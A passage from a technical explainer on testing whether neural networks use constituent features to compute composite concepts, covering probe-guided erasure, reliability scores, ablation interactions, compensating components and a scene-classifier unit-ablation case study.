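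Some of the erasures were also incomplete. After INLP had removed 100 directions from the LSTMs trained on parity, new probes were still 86% accurate, although the networks had lost almost all their performance. By Jiang's own argument, that result can't show necessity. Mamba-2 provides the best evidence, because the accuracy of new probes fell to 52% on parity (chance is 50%) and 18% on S3 (chance is 17%). Even for Mamba-2, though, the random directions matched the deleted ones only in number. Jiang did match variance when deleting single directions, choosing 200 random ones within 20% of the probe direction's variance, and deleting any of these barely reduced performance.

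On brackets, INLP reached the limit of 100 directions in every network, and new probes were still 31 to 45% accurate (chance is 9%). Deleting 100 random directions lowered performance by 0.31 to 0.64, because little of the activation was left. The comparison with random deletion is more informative at 32 directions. The evidence there is clear for the transformer and both Mambas, but weaker for the LSTM and GRU, which random deletion also harmed.

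A single failed probe doesn't prove that the information is gone. The result for Mamba on parity varied widely between runs, and in one run INLP needed only 23 directions to bring a new probe down to 51.4% accuracy, yet the network still solved the task. The probe missing a weak signal is a more likely explanation than the network using a nonlinear encoding. The deletion was at the last layer, where the network's output layer is itself much like a linear probe, so another linear probe should have been able to do as well. But the probe's training penalized large weights, whereas the output layer only has to give the right answer the higher score, by however small a margin.

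Erasure was harder in pretrained models. Jiang fine-tuned Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, which have 768 numbers per activation, and let INLP remove up to 256 directions. Classifier accuracy fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs.

| Task and model | New probe's accuracy | Drop after INLP | Drop after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Pythia | 54% | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Parity, Mamba | 64% | 0.89 | 0.01 |
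| Brackets, Pythia | 42% | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Brackets, Mamba | 49% | 0.71 | 0.10 |

Jiang treats these drops as lower bounds on the drops that complete erasure would cause. That is right only if the deleted directions contained nothing else that the models depended on.

Jiang also warns against choosing the layer to edit by probe accuracy alone. In Pythia-160M, the bracket probe was most accurate at layer 11, but deleting its direction did the most harm at layer 7. In Mamba-130M, these were layers 23 and 19. In the small networks, several layers often tied at 100% accuracy, so the "best" layer changed from run to run. The small Mamba lost 12 to 14% of its performance on brackets when the edit was at layer 2 and none when it was at layer 3, which looked like a difference between networks. Jiang therefore uses the earliest layer whose probe accuracy is within half a percentage point of the best.

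### Information that comes back

A new probe can fail to find a feature at the edited layer but succeed at the next. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026), LEACE erased a measure of spatial extent from the output of a network's first block. A linear probe explained 90% of the variation in this measure before the edit, and a new probe trained after the edit explained none of it. But one attention step later, the measure was almost as readable as it would have been without the edit.

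This can happen because linear erasure leaves nonlinear traces, and the next layer may turn them into something a linear probe can detect. In an earlier example, an activation had two entries, a and b, each 1 or −1, and the picture contained wheels exactly when they matched. No linear probe can detect wheels there. Suppose the next layer has one neuron that computes a + b and another that computes −a − b, and each replaces a negative result with zero. Their sum is 2 when the entries match and 0 when they don't, so a linear probe can detect wheels perfectly.

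The astronomy study points out that such measurements don't show whether the network rebuilt the erased representation or formed a different one. Either way, the network may compute the composite from the resulting representation, so it is safer to repeat the erasure at each layer before the composite appears.

Two stronger checks at the edited layer can give early warning that the edit left information behind. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) uses a small neural network as the new probe, and also trains separate linear probes within each class of the task, which can find information that is linearly readable only in part of the data.

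Probes need adapting when the task is to recognize a composite such as "A and B". Every input with the composite contains A, so a probe for A has nothing to distinguish within that class. In the other class, A and B never occur together, so a probe that predicts A whenever B is absent will have a balanced accuracy of 75% even if the edit has removed A completely. Training one probe on inputs with B and another on inputs without B avoids this problem.

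### Other features and random deletions

The simplest way to look for side damage is to train new probes for other labelled features on the edited activations and compare them with probes trained on the originals. Another way is to run the network on unrelated tasks. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses this second check after erasing three concepts from BERT with LEACE, and also makes random edits of matching energy. Across five tasks, the erasures passed 8 of 11 tests of whether their effects were specific to the right concept. In one of the failures, erasing negation at layer 6 lowered accuracy from 59% to 45.7% on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, but erasing it at deeper layers helped slightly on average, which a test of layer 6 alone would have missed.

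Random deletions can also do more harm than the chosen ones. Jiang found that deleting the parity probe's direction from the pretrained Mamba did no more damage than deleting a random direction at 22 of the 24 layers. For brackets, deleting the probe's ten directions did more damage than deleting ten random ones at every layer of Pythia-160M and at 19 of Mamba's 24 layers. A drop reported without a random control could therefore mean very little, especially in the early layers.

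### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

Canby and colleagues turned these concerns into three scores. They train "validation probes" on unedited activations, using different data from the probes that guide the edit, and then apply them to the edited activations. Completeness measures how fully the edit changed its target:

C = 1 − D(P, P*) for a counterfactual edit

C = 1 − (k / (k − 1)) × D(P, uniform) for a removal

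P is the set of probabilities that the validation probe gives to the feature's k possible values. P* gives the desired value a probability of 1, and "uniform" gives each value a probability of 1/k. D is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities.

Suppose the probe assigns "plural" a probability of 0.9 after an edit. Completeness is 0.9 if the edit was meant to change singular to plural, but if it was meant to remove grammatical number, D is 0.4 and completeness is only 0.2.

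Selectivity measures how little the probabilities for another feature changed:

S = 1 − D(P after, P before) / m

where m is the largest change possible from the original probabilities. Reliability combines the two scores:

R = 2CS / (C + S)

The overall score is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, which is low if either one is low. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity, but its overall score is still low because it lacks completeness.

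Canby and colleagues tested BERT on sentences like "The boy with the keys [blank] the door". They edited the grammatical number of the subject ("boy") and measured selectivity on the number of the other noun ("keys"). They trained the validation probes on data in which the two numbers were independent. The table shows the results at the last layer, with each method at the strength where it was most reliable. FGSM takes one large step along the gradient of a nonlinear probe, PGD takes many small ones, and AutoAttack combines several such methods.

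| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Counterfactual | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Counterfactual | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Counterfactual | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Counterfactual | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The gradient-based methods were the most reliable at layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable at layers 10 to 12. INLP and RLACE were the least reliable at nearly every layer. More reliable edits also tended to change BERT's answers more, which Canby and colleagues take as support for the reliability scores. However, they measured selectivity on only one other feature, so an edit could score well and still damage many others.

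Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, applied the same scores to two other language models. They also introduced a method called HDMI, which needs no probe to guide it. HDMI changes the activation in whatever direction most increases the model's score for one word relative to another, such as "are" relative to "is". These are their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same collection of sentences:

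| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| AlterRep | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| PGD | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| FGSM | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

AlterRep again did better than the gradient-based methods that use a probe. But in the much smaller Pythia-70M, its selectivity was only 0.32, which made it less reliable than FGSM. A ranking from one model may therefore not hold in another. The study did not test removal methods.

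Despite its high scores, HDMI is also unsuitable for testing whether an output depends on a feature. It pushes the model towards a different answer, so the answer will change whether or not the model normally relies on the subject's number. To test a composite concept, the edit has to target the constituent without using the composite or the output as a guide.

### Why frozen and refitted probes disagree

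Completeness relies on a frozen probe, while Jiang's check relies on a refitted one, and they can give opposite verdicts on the same edit.

| Edit | Frozen probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|
| Changes (y, y) to (0, y) | Undecided, completeness 1 | 100% accurate |
| Moves every activation to one point | 95% sure of "singular", completeness 0.1 | At chance |

In the first row, the frozen probe uses only the entry that the edit deleted, so it misses the surviving copy. In the second row, the edit removed all the information, but the one remaining point happens to lie on the frozen probe's "singular" side. The completeness formula penalizes the probe's confidence whether or not its answers still depend on the input.

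INLP's score of 0.33 in BERT means that the validation probe still gave either singular or plural a probability of about 83% on average. That could be because grammatical number could still be read from the edited activations, or because, as Canby and colleagues suspect, the probe had no basis for classifying such activations.

There is still a good reason to freeze the probe. The network's later layers are also frozen and can't adapt to the edit, so a probe trained on edited activations may find information that the network can't use. But the later layers may also use a copy of the information that the frozen probe ignores. To claim that a composite survives without a constituent, an experimenter needs to show that refitted probes fail to detect the constituent. If a frozen probe still makes confident predictions after that, the edit may have given later layers a false value instead of removing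 the true one.

### Probes that pick up other features

Even if an edit removes its target completely, the probe that guided it may have learned features other than the target. Kumar and colleagues prove that this can happen when the target alone is enough for the probe to classify every example correctly.

Their proof concerns max-margin probes, which place the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples. If another feature matches the target in those examples, making the boundary depend partly on that feature increases this distance, so the probe will use it. The usual logistic probes approach the same boundary if the classes are separable and training lasts long enough.

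Suppose an activation has one entry for windows and one for wheels, and the network detects wheels less strongly when a picture has both or neither. Pictures with only windows, only wheels, both, and neither are equally common.

| Picture | Windows, wheels | After deleting the probe's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Both | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Wheels only | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| Windows only | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |
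| Neither | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |

A wheel probe with direction (0, 1) classifies every picture correctly, and the nearest examples are at a distance of 1 from its boundary. The direction (1, 1) also classifies every picture correctly but increases that distance to √2, so the max-margin probe gives windows and wheels equal weight. Deleting this probe's direction sets the window entry to zero in half the pictures. If a later layer uses only windows and guesses on those pictures, its accuracy will fall from 100% to 75%, and someone running an ablation test would wrongly conclude that the layer depends on wheels.

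This happens even though wheels and windows are uncorrelated in the data, so balancing the four combinations isn't always enough. Mean projection and LEACE wouldn't change the window entry in this example, because its average is the same with and without wheels, but they would if the two features were correlated.

Kumar and colleagues also show that further rounds of INLP can't undo such mixing and may eventually remove everything. In one artificial task, they used INLP to remove sentence length from a classifier that looked for number words. The classifier didn't use length, but repeated INLP reduced its accuracy to 50% at every level of correlation they tried between length and the correct answer. When the two agreed in 80% of examples, stopping early made the classifier sensitive to length, and changing the length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

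One paper concludes that amnesic probing is flawed, since a drop in performance after INLP doesn't show that the network was using the feature. As a sanity check, it proposes applying the same edit to a classifier that is known not to use the feature. Any drop in that classifier's performance must come from the edit damaging other features.

Canby and colleagues reply that such critiques show only what happens when a model is retrained after an edit, and that they cover removal but not counterfactual edits. The first point doesn't fit the main INLP experiments of Kumar and colleagues, who kept the classifier frozen. The second is fair, but Canby and colleagues also argue from their BERT results that the most serious problems mostly affect removal, and their own selectivity scores don't support this. Kumar and colleagues are mainly concerned with damage to other features, and the removal methods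 INLP and RLACE did less such damage than any counterfactual method, though they lacked completeness. Counterfactual edits therefore need the sanity check just as much.

### A decision rule

*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) combines several of these checks into an explicit rule. It examines three networks trained on recordings of the brain's electrical activity, five clinical tasks such as classifying sleep stages, and 63 features that researchers traditionally calculate from such recordings. A feature counts as used by a network on a task if it meets four conditions:

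1. A probe can predict the feature on validation data. It must explain at least 4% of the variation and beat probes trained on shuffled or random values by at least one percentage point. (There are also smaller requirements about layers and about features with several components.)
2. Erasing the feature lowers performance on separate test data, and the 95% confidence interval for the drop lies entirely above zero.
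3. The drop remains statistically significant after a correction for testing 63 features at once, with the false discovery rate held below 5%.
4. The drop is larger than the one caused by deleting a random set of directions.

Of the 945 combinations of network, task and feature, 648 met all four conditions. In another 199 the feature was readable but didn't meet the conditions for use, and in the remaining 98 it wasn't readable enough to test.

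The rule leaves out two of the most important checks, one of which is whether the edit removed the feature. The study tests this by refitting a probe after each erasure, and flags the result if the new probe explains more than 35% of what the original did (or more than 2% of the variation, if that is higher). But the flag doesn't affect the verdict, so a feature can count as used even if the edit failed to remove it. The threshold is also generous. If the original probe explained 80% of the variation, the new one could still explain 28% without being flagged.

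The rule also doesn't require other features to survive the edit, although some of the 63 correlate with each other above 0.8. Erasing one of these probably removes much of another, so the count of 648 may include features that the networks don't use. To test a composite concept, the rule needs two more conditions. New probes for the erased constituent must fail at every layer from the edit to the composite, and probes for the other constituents must still succeed.

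## Measuring and interpreting the effect on the composite concept

Once the checks show that an edit removed the constituent and little else, the experimenter can measure the effect on the composite. The apparent size of that effect depends on where they measure it and on which score they count as a complete loss.

### The output, a frozen probe or a refitted probe

Suppose an experimenter removes "wheel" at layer 3, and a probe can normally detect "car" at layer 8. The experimenter can check the network's final score for "car", apply the original probe to the layer 8 activations after the edit (a frozen probe), or train a new probe on those activations (a refitted probe).

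Only the output shows whether the edit matters for what the network does, but the edit may have affected the car concept even if the output is unchanged. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking, but would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. Similarly, a later feature can depend on a constituent, and the output can depend on that later feature, even though the output doesn't depend on the constituent.

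Mueller gives an example from Pythia-70M, which can continue a numbered list. An earlier search for features that affect the model's output had found a layer-3 feature for "next item in a sequence", but nothing feeding into it. Mueller repeated the search, this time measuring effects on that feature's activation, and found features for particular numbers, which fed into features for lists of numbers, which fed into features for increasing lists. This is only one feature, and Mueller labelled its inputs by hand, but it shows that measuring effects on the composite can reveal constituents that measuring effects on the output misses.

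A frozen probe measures the composite in its usual form, which later layers learned to use. It can fail even if the edit only shifted the composite's encoding. A refitted probe adapts to such a shift, but it may compute part of the composite itself. If a layer stores wheels and windows separately, as 1 or 0, a linear probe can detect "wheels and windows" by adding the two and checking whether the total is above 1.5, so its success doesn't show that the network has combined them. However, no probe can score above the floor without information about the missing constituent, so a refitted probe that does so on new inputs shows that some of this information remained after the edit.

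The three readouts can disagree in several ways.

| Output | Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Holds | Holds | The output also uses the constituent directly, or the edit damaged something other than the composite |
| Holds | Falls | Holds | The composite changed form, and later layers can cope with the new form or don't need it |
| Holds | Falls | Falls | Later layers restore the composite or use another route |
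| Falls | Falls | Holds | The information survives in a form that later layers can't use |

*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) reports the third kind of disagreement in networks that make predictions from tables of data. When the researchers skipped a layer, predictions read off right after that layer were sometimes much worse, but the final predictions hardly changed. One of the networks, TabPFN-2.5, usually didn't recover from damage to its early layers. An experimenter should therefore measure the composite at several layers after the edit as well as at the output.

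For measuring the effect on the output, *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) favors the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers. Logits are the scores that a model converts into probabilities. Accuracy changes only when an answer flips. In the earlier example where a network computes 2 × wheels + windows, erasing wheels lowered the score from 3 to 1 without changing any answers. Probabilities also distort effects, since adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. General damage to the network tends to make all the logits more alike, which can shrink the logit difference, so the logits should also be checked separately.

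### How much of the composite is lost

The normalised drop expresses the damage as a share of the largest loss that missing information alone can explain:

normalised drop = (clean − edited) / (clean − floor)

The normalized drop is 0 if ablation doesn't change the composite concept's score and 1 if the score falls to the floor. Jiang's relative drop uses the same formula with chance as the floor, but chance is often the wrong floor for a composite concept.

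Suppose balanced accuracy on "A and B" falls from 0.98 to 0.85 after an edit removes A. If A and B are independent and each is present in half the inputs, a network that still has B can reach 5/6. With that as the floor, accuracy has fallen by 0.13 out of a possible 0.147, or 89%, so the network has lost nearly everything that A contributes. With a floor of 1/2, the normalised drop would be only 0.13 / 0.48, or 27%, and the network would seem to make little use of A.

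The higher floor also magnifies errors. An uncertainty of 0.02 in the edited accuracy becomes one of 14 percentage points in the normalised drop. This is another reason to score only the inputs that contain B, where the floor is 1/2.

A network can also score below the floor, because the floor is based on the best possible use of the remaining information, and a frozen network can't adapt to the ablation. Suppose a network outputs "A and B" when a + b is above some threshold, where a and b are 1 or 0. Before ablation, any threshold between 1 and 2 classifies every input correctly. Mean ablation sets a to 0.5, so the sum becomes 1.5 on inputs with B and 0.5 on the rest.

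- If the threshold is 1.4, the network answers "present" whenever it detects B, and scores 5/6.
- If the threshold is 1.6, the network never answers "present", and scores 1/2. Its normalised drop is 300%.

The two networks use A in the same way and lose the same information, so a drop above 100% does not prove collateral damage. Retraining only the readout on the edited activations can help to check for such damage. In this example, a new threshold brings the second network back up to 5/6. If a retrained readout stays well below the floor, the edit probably removed something besides A.

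The errors can also help show whether the ablation affected more than A. Without A, a network can't distinguish inputs with both features from inputs with only B, but it should still reject every input without B, as both of these networks do. Errors on inputs without B suggest that the ablation damaged B or gave later layers a misleading value. Ravfogel and colleagues used the same idea in their control sentences with two plural nouns.

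### Causes that single removals miss

A composite concept can survive the ablation of a constituent even if the network uses that constituent. Mueller argues that removing one thing at a time systematically misses certain causes, and illustrates this with two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. If both rocks hit it together, neither throw was necessary, because the other would have broken the bottle anyway, which philosophers call overdetermination. If Suzy's rock arrives first, it breaks the bottle and pre-empts Billy's, which would have broken the bottle if she hadn't thrown.

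Overdetermination can arise when two neurons feed a third whose response levels off. If either one alone can bring the third close to its maximum, removing the other has little effect. The two neurons don't need to detect the same thing. In Mueller's example, a detector for geographical terms and one for political terms both feed a feature that predicts country names. On a narrow set of questions, the two detectors may look interchangeable, and only more varied data would reveal the difference.

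Pre-emption is easier to find than simultaneous overdetermination, because an experimenter can remove the known cause and look for components that then become important. Mueller noted in 2024 that researchers had found pre-emption in language models but had not yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in large ones. Contributions to the same effect usually add up, so each one still makes a measurable difference.

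Ablating a lower-level feature can have no measurable effect on the composite concept either because the network encodes that feature more than once or because the ablation didn't fully erase it. Refitting probes after the ablation may reveal what remains, which the experimenter can then erase too.

Mean ablation can produce a misleading null result even if it removes all the information. For example, if a neuron outputs 12 for pictures with wheels and 10 for pictures without, and 90% of the pictures have wheels, its mean is 11.8. Setting it to 11.8 everywhere gives later layers an almost normal wheel signal, so the network will probably still detect "car" in every picture with wheels. The damage will appear in the pictures without wheels, so an experimenter who tests only on cars will miss it.

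### Removing features singly, together and in reverse

To find out whether two constituents can replace each other, the experimenter removes each one alone and then both. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, define the interaction between two removals as

interaction = effect of removing both − effect of removing A − effect of removing B

The table shows the loss in strength of a composite that has strength 1 when both A and B are present. The last column shows the composite's strength after the experimenter adds A alone to an input with neither feature.

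| How the network uses A and B | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Interaction | Strength with A added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both (AND) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Needs either (OR) | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1 |
| Adds them | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Uses neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing both features together distinguishes a network that needs at least one of them from a network that uses neither. With three constituents, it is practical to test all seven combinations. The number roughly doubles with each additional feature, so Mueller suggests a step-by-step search when there are many candidates. Removing features together also deletes more of the activation, so the random control has to delete correspondingly more.

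The interaction should be calculated from a continuous score, because accuracy can make an additive network look like an OR. If a network computes 2 × wheels + windows, its score for a car is 3. Removing wheels lowers the score by 2, removing windows lowers it by 1, and removing both lowers it by 3, so the interaction is zero. But accuracy stays at 100% when either feature is removed alone and falls to 50% when both are removed.

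Heimersheim and Nanda recommend copying activations between two runs in both directions. Copying part of the activation from a run without the behaviour into a run with it shows whether that part is necessary for the behaviour. Copying in the opposite direction shows whether it is sufficient. The two tests can identify different inputs. As the table shows, removing one input at a time finds both inputs of an AND and neither input of an OR, while restoring one at a time does the reverse. For edits that don't use matched inputs, Mueller likewise recommends removing a feature where it is active and injecting it where it isn't.

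Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, used this difference to sort the connections inside GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model. They labelled a connection AND if only removal found it, OR if only restoration did, and additive if both did. They then removed one or two connections into the same component. Removing two AND connections did about as much harm as removing one, while removing two additive connections did much more harm than removing one. Removing a single OR connection had little effect, but this result is partly circular because OR connections were defined as ones that removal had missed. The OR connections mostly came from components with the same function, and the AND connections from components with different functions. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) also proposes combining removal and restoration.

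In a deep network, restoring a late activation can repair a prediction even when earlier steps are still disrupted. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. Removing any one of the two words, the head's output or the neuron's output breaks the prediction, but restoring the neuron's output alone repairs it, because that output already contains the result of the earlier steps. To show that a constituent is sufficient, an experimenter therefore has to restore it before the layer where the composite appears, because a later activation may already include the composite.

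### Later components that compensate

Later parts of a network may also respond to an edit and hide its effect. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output for other prompts, and compared two measures of the layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's preferred next word, with everything else held constant. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the rest of the network can respond.

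McGrath and colleagues expected the total effect of removing a layer to be at least as large as its direct effect, since the removal should also disrupt later layers that use its output. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller. A later attention layer often increased its contribution, and some late MLP layers, which process each position separately, lowered the preferred word's logit less than they normally do. At middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the drop in that logit. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, can't be the cause because the model was trained without it. The study left open whether the later layers replace the missing features or only their effect on the output. Refitting probes at later layers can help settle this for a constituent feature.

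Gong and colleagues examined a well-known example in GPT-2 Small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads help the model answer "Mary". Removing all three changed the logit difference between the right and wrong names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

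A backup that does nothing in the intact network looks like an irrelevant component. Gong and colleagues therefore rank each head by how much the effect of removing it grows once the three main heads are gone. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this ranking scored 0.94 at identifying the known backups, compared with 0.67 for the best method that examines only the intact network. The score fell to 0.40 when they instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, so the backups are specific to the heads they replace.

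They also removed the main heads while holding the recovered backups at their normal outputs, and the model's preference for the right name fell sharply. The same test works for a composite concept, provided the experimenter freezes only the suspected backups, because freezing the components that normally compute "car" from "wheel" would restore the original composite.

#### Backup or counterweight

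Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) propose in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much apparent repair comes from components that always oppose a signal in proportion to its strength. When an edit removes the signal, their opposition stops too, which looks like a new compensating response.

Suppose one component adds 10 to the score for "car". In one network, a backup component adds 7 only if the first fails. In another network, a second component always subtracts 70% of what the first adds.

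| Removed | Score with a backup | Score with a counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 3 |
| Main component | 7 | 0 |
| Backup or counterweight | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

In both networks, removing a component that adds 10 lowers the score by only 3. That is 30% of the first network's score but all of the second's, so only the second depends heavily on the component. The normalised drop shows this difference, and so does removing the second component alone.

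Ahmad and colleagues tested their idea on four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers weakened this signal in steps, rather than deleting it, and measured how other components responded. The responses were close to linear in signal strength, whereas a backup that switches on should do nothing until the signal falls below some level. Lines fitted to three signal strengths predicted the response at two others reasonably well. Of 81 downstream directions, 52 counteracted the signal, 16 reinforced it, and 13 showed no reliable response. These proportions may not be typical, because the researchers had selected directions linked to words for truth and falsehood.

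They also found that seven of the ten heads they could test on the "Mary and John" task were counterweights. This fits poorly with the idea that backups are dormant, although three heads did not follow the pattern and one could act as both a backup and a counterweight. Removing the three main heads reduces GPT-2 Small's preference for the right name by only about 11%, so the model does seem able to do the task without them.

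Opposition between layers is common in normal operation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added to the residual stream. When they doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they cancelled the contribution, some early layers added part of it back, though the researchers caution that such extreme edits put a model in states it never normally reaches. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern between neighbouring layers, so the pattern can't explain GPT-2's backup heads. Opposition between layers is another reason to measure a composite at more than one layer, since the next layer may remove part of what a probe has found.

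### When the composite falls

A fall in the composite also has several possible explanations. The edit may have damaged other features, which the earlier checks and the pattern of errors can reveal. It may have created an activation unlike any the network normally produces, or damaged a composite that the edited layer already contained.

Ahmad and colleagues offer a way to measure how unusual an edited value is. They take two matched inputs that differ in the feature, and define the dose of an edit as

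λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

where v is the new value, m is the midpoint between the two inputs' normal values, and Δ is the partner's value minus the original's. A dose of 1 leaves the value unchanged, 0 puts it at the midpoint, and −1 gives it the partner's value. For the wheel neuron, m is 11. For a picture with wheels, Δ is 10 − 12 = −2, and the formula simplifies to λ = v − 11. Mean ablation in a balanced dataset is therefore a dose of 0, and swapping in the value from a picture without wheels is a dose of −1. Zero ablation is a dose of −11. Instead of removing the wheel signal, it sends a "no wheels" signal far stronger than any real picture would produce. In the experiments on true and false statements, the straight-line pattern held only between −1 and 1, so the effect of an extreme edit is a poor guide to what happens within the normal range.

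A value inside the normal range can be unnatural too. Mueller describes a pair of neurons whose activations always lie on a circle. Their mean is the centre of the circle, a point that no input produces. One test is to replace the constituent's value with its value on a matched input where the constituent is absent. If the composite falls after erasure but not after this more natural swap, the unusual activation probably caused the drop.

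The remaining explanation is that the layer already held the composite, so that erasing A damaged it directly. Checking for this with a linear probe is harder than it seems, since the probe can combine A and B itself. An XOR probe helps, because

A XOR B = A + B − 2 × (A AND B)

If the layer stores only the separate features A and B, a linear probe for XOR can classify at most three of their four combinations correctly. If the layer also stores the conjunction "A and B", the probe can classify all four. Failure on XOR is evidence that the network has not yet combined the features. If the probe succeeds, the layer contains some combination of them, but not necessarily the composite in question.

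### From results to conclusions

Even a clean drop does not show how the network uses the constituent. Geiger and colleagues describe an erasure experiment as a causal model with three variables: the input, the output and a switch that records whether the experimenter has erased the concept. No variable represents the concept's value, so the experiment can only show whether a network uses the concept. For example, a detector for "windows and wheels" and a detector for "windows but no wheels" would both fall to 5/6 after losing wheels. A counterfactual edit distinguishes them, because adding wheels to a picture with windows turns the first on and the second off.

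Except where noted, the table is for experiments in which the experimenter edited a layer earlier than the one where the composite appears, refitted probes could not detect the constituent at any layer from the edit up to the composite, the other constituents survived, and matched random deletions did little harm. All the conclusions apply only to the inputs and layers tested.

| Result | Strongest conclusion |
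|---|---|
| The composite falls to its floor | The network needs the erased encoding to compute the composite |
| The composite falls below its floor, but a retrained readout returns to the floor | The same, and the frozen layers could not make full use of what was left |
| The composite falls partway | The network uses the erased encoding but also gets some of the information elsewhere |
| The composite does not change | The network does not need the erased encoding, though it may use another encoding or a correlated feature |
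| The composite does not change, and refitted probes still find the constituent | None, because the edit was incomplete |
| Neither constituent matters alone, but removing both lowers the composite | The network uses at least one of them and can do without either |
| The composite falls only when the experimenter holds a later component at its normal output | That component compensates for the loss |
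| Erasing the constituent has no effect, but changing its value changes the composite | The network uses the constituent but does not need it |
| Adding the constituent to an input that lacks it makes the composite appear | The constituent is sufficient, given whatever else the input contains |
| Both composite probes fall, but the output does not | The composite at that layer depends on the constituent, but the output does not need the composite there |
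| The composite falls just as far after matched random deletions | None, because general damage could explain the fall |
| The composite falls, but the edited layer already contained it | None about how the network computes the composite |

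## Removing object detectors from scene classifiers

"Ski resort" is a composite concept in a loose sense, because most ski resorts have snow, mountains, trees and houses. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues tested whether an image classifier recognises scenes like this through the objects in them. The classifier was VGG-16, a convolutional design from 2014. It had been trained on 1.8 million photographs, with no object labels, to recognise 365 kinds of scene, and it classified 53.3% of new photographs correctly.

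### Matching units to objects

The experiment focuses on the last of the network's 13 convolutional layers, which has 512 units. The network applies each unit as a filter across the whole picture, producing a 14 × 14 map of where the unit responds. Three more layers turn these maps into scores for the 365 scenes.

Bau and colleagues labelled the units with a method called network dissection:

1. For each unit, find the level that its output exceeds at only 1% of positions across all pictures, and mark the regions above that level.
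2. Use a separate segmentation network to outline 1,825 kinds of object, part, material and colour in the same pictures.
3. For each unit and concept, divide the area where the two regions overlap by the area that either one covers. This is the intersection over union (IoU).
4. Label the unit with the concept that scores highest, and ignore matches below 4%.

The 4% threshold is stricter than it sounds. If snow covers 5% of the total picture area, a unit that marks only snow can score at most 1/5, or 20%. The segmentation network also makes many mistakes, with an average IoU of only 23.4% for objects.

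By this standard, the layer had units for 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. One unit matched aeroplanes with an IoU of 9%. On photographs from another collection, its peak output alone could separate airliners and warplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy.

### The ski-resort experiment

Bau and colleagues then set one unit at a time to zero, without retraining the network, and measured how well it could still tell ski resorts from all other scenes. The four units whose removal did the most damage were labeled snow, mountain, house and tree. Next, they removed units in groups. They ranked the units on training pictures and measured the damage on new ones, so chance differences in the ranking don't inflate the results.

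| Units removed | Ski resort (balanced accuracy) | All 365 scenes (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The other scenes followed the same pattern. Removing the 20 most important units for a scene reduced balanced accuracy for that scene to an average of 53.0%, where chance is 50%. Removing the other 492 units instead lowered it by only 3.6 points on average.

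Balanced accuracy understates the damage. If the network counts as answering "ski resort" only when that label scores highest of all 365, it will rarely give that answer for other scenes. A fall from 81.4% to 64.0% then means that it recognises about 28 ski resorts in 100 instead of 63. Removing 20 units lowers that to about 7.

The small change in accuracy over all scenes is weaker evidence of selectivity than it seems. Ski resorts are only 1 in 365 test pictures, so they account for about 0.15 points of the 0.7-point fall, and the rest comes from other scenes. If that remaining loss is mostly in ski slopes and snowy mountains, it supports the idea that the units detect snow, but if it is spread evenly across scenes, it suggests general harm to the network.

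### What the result shows

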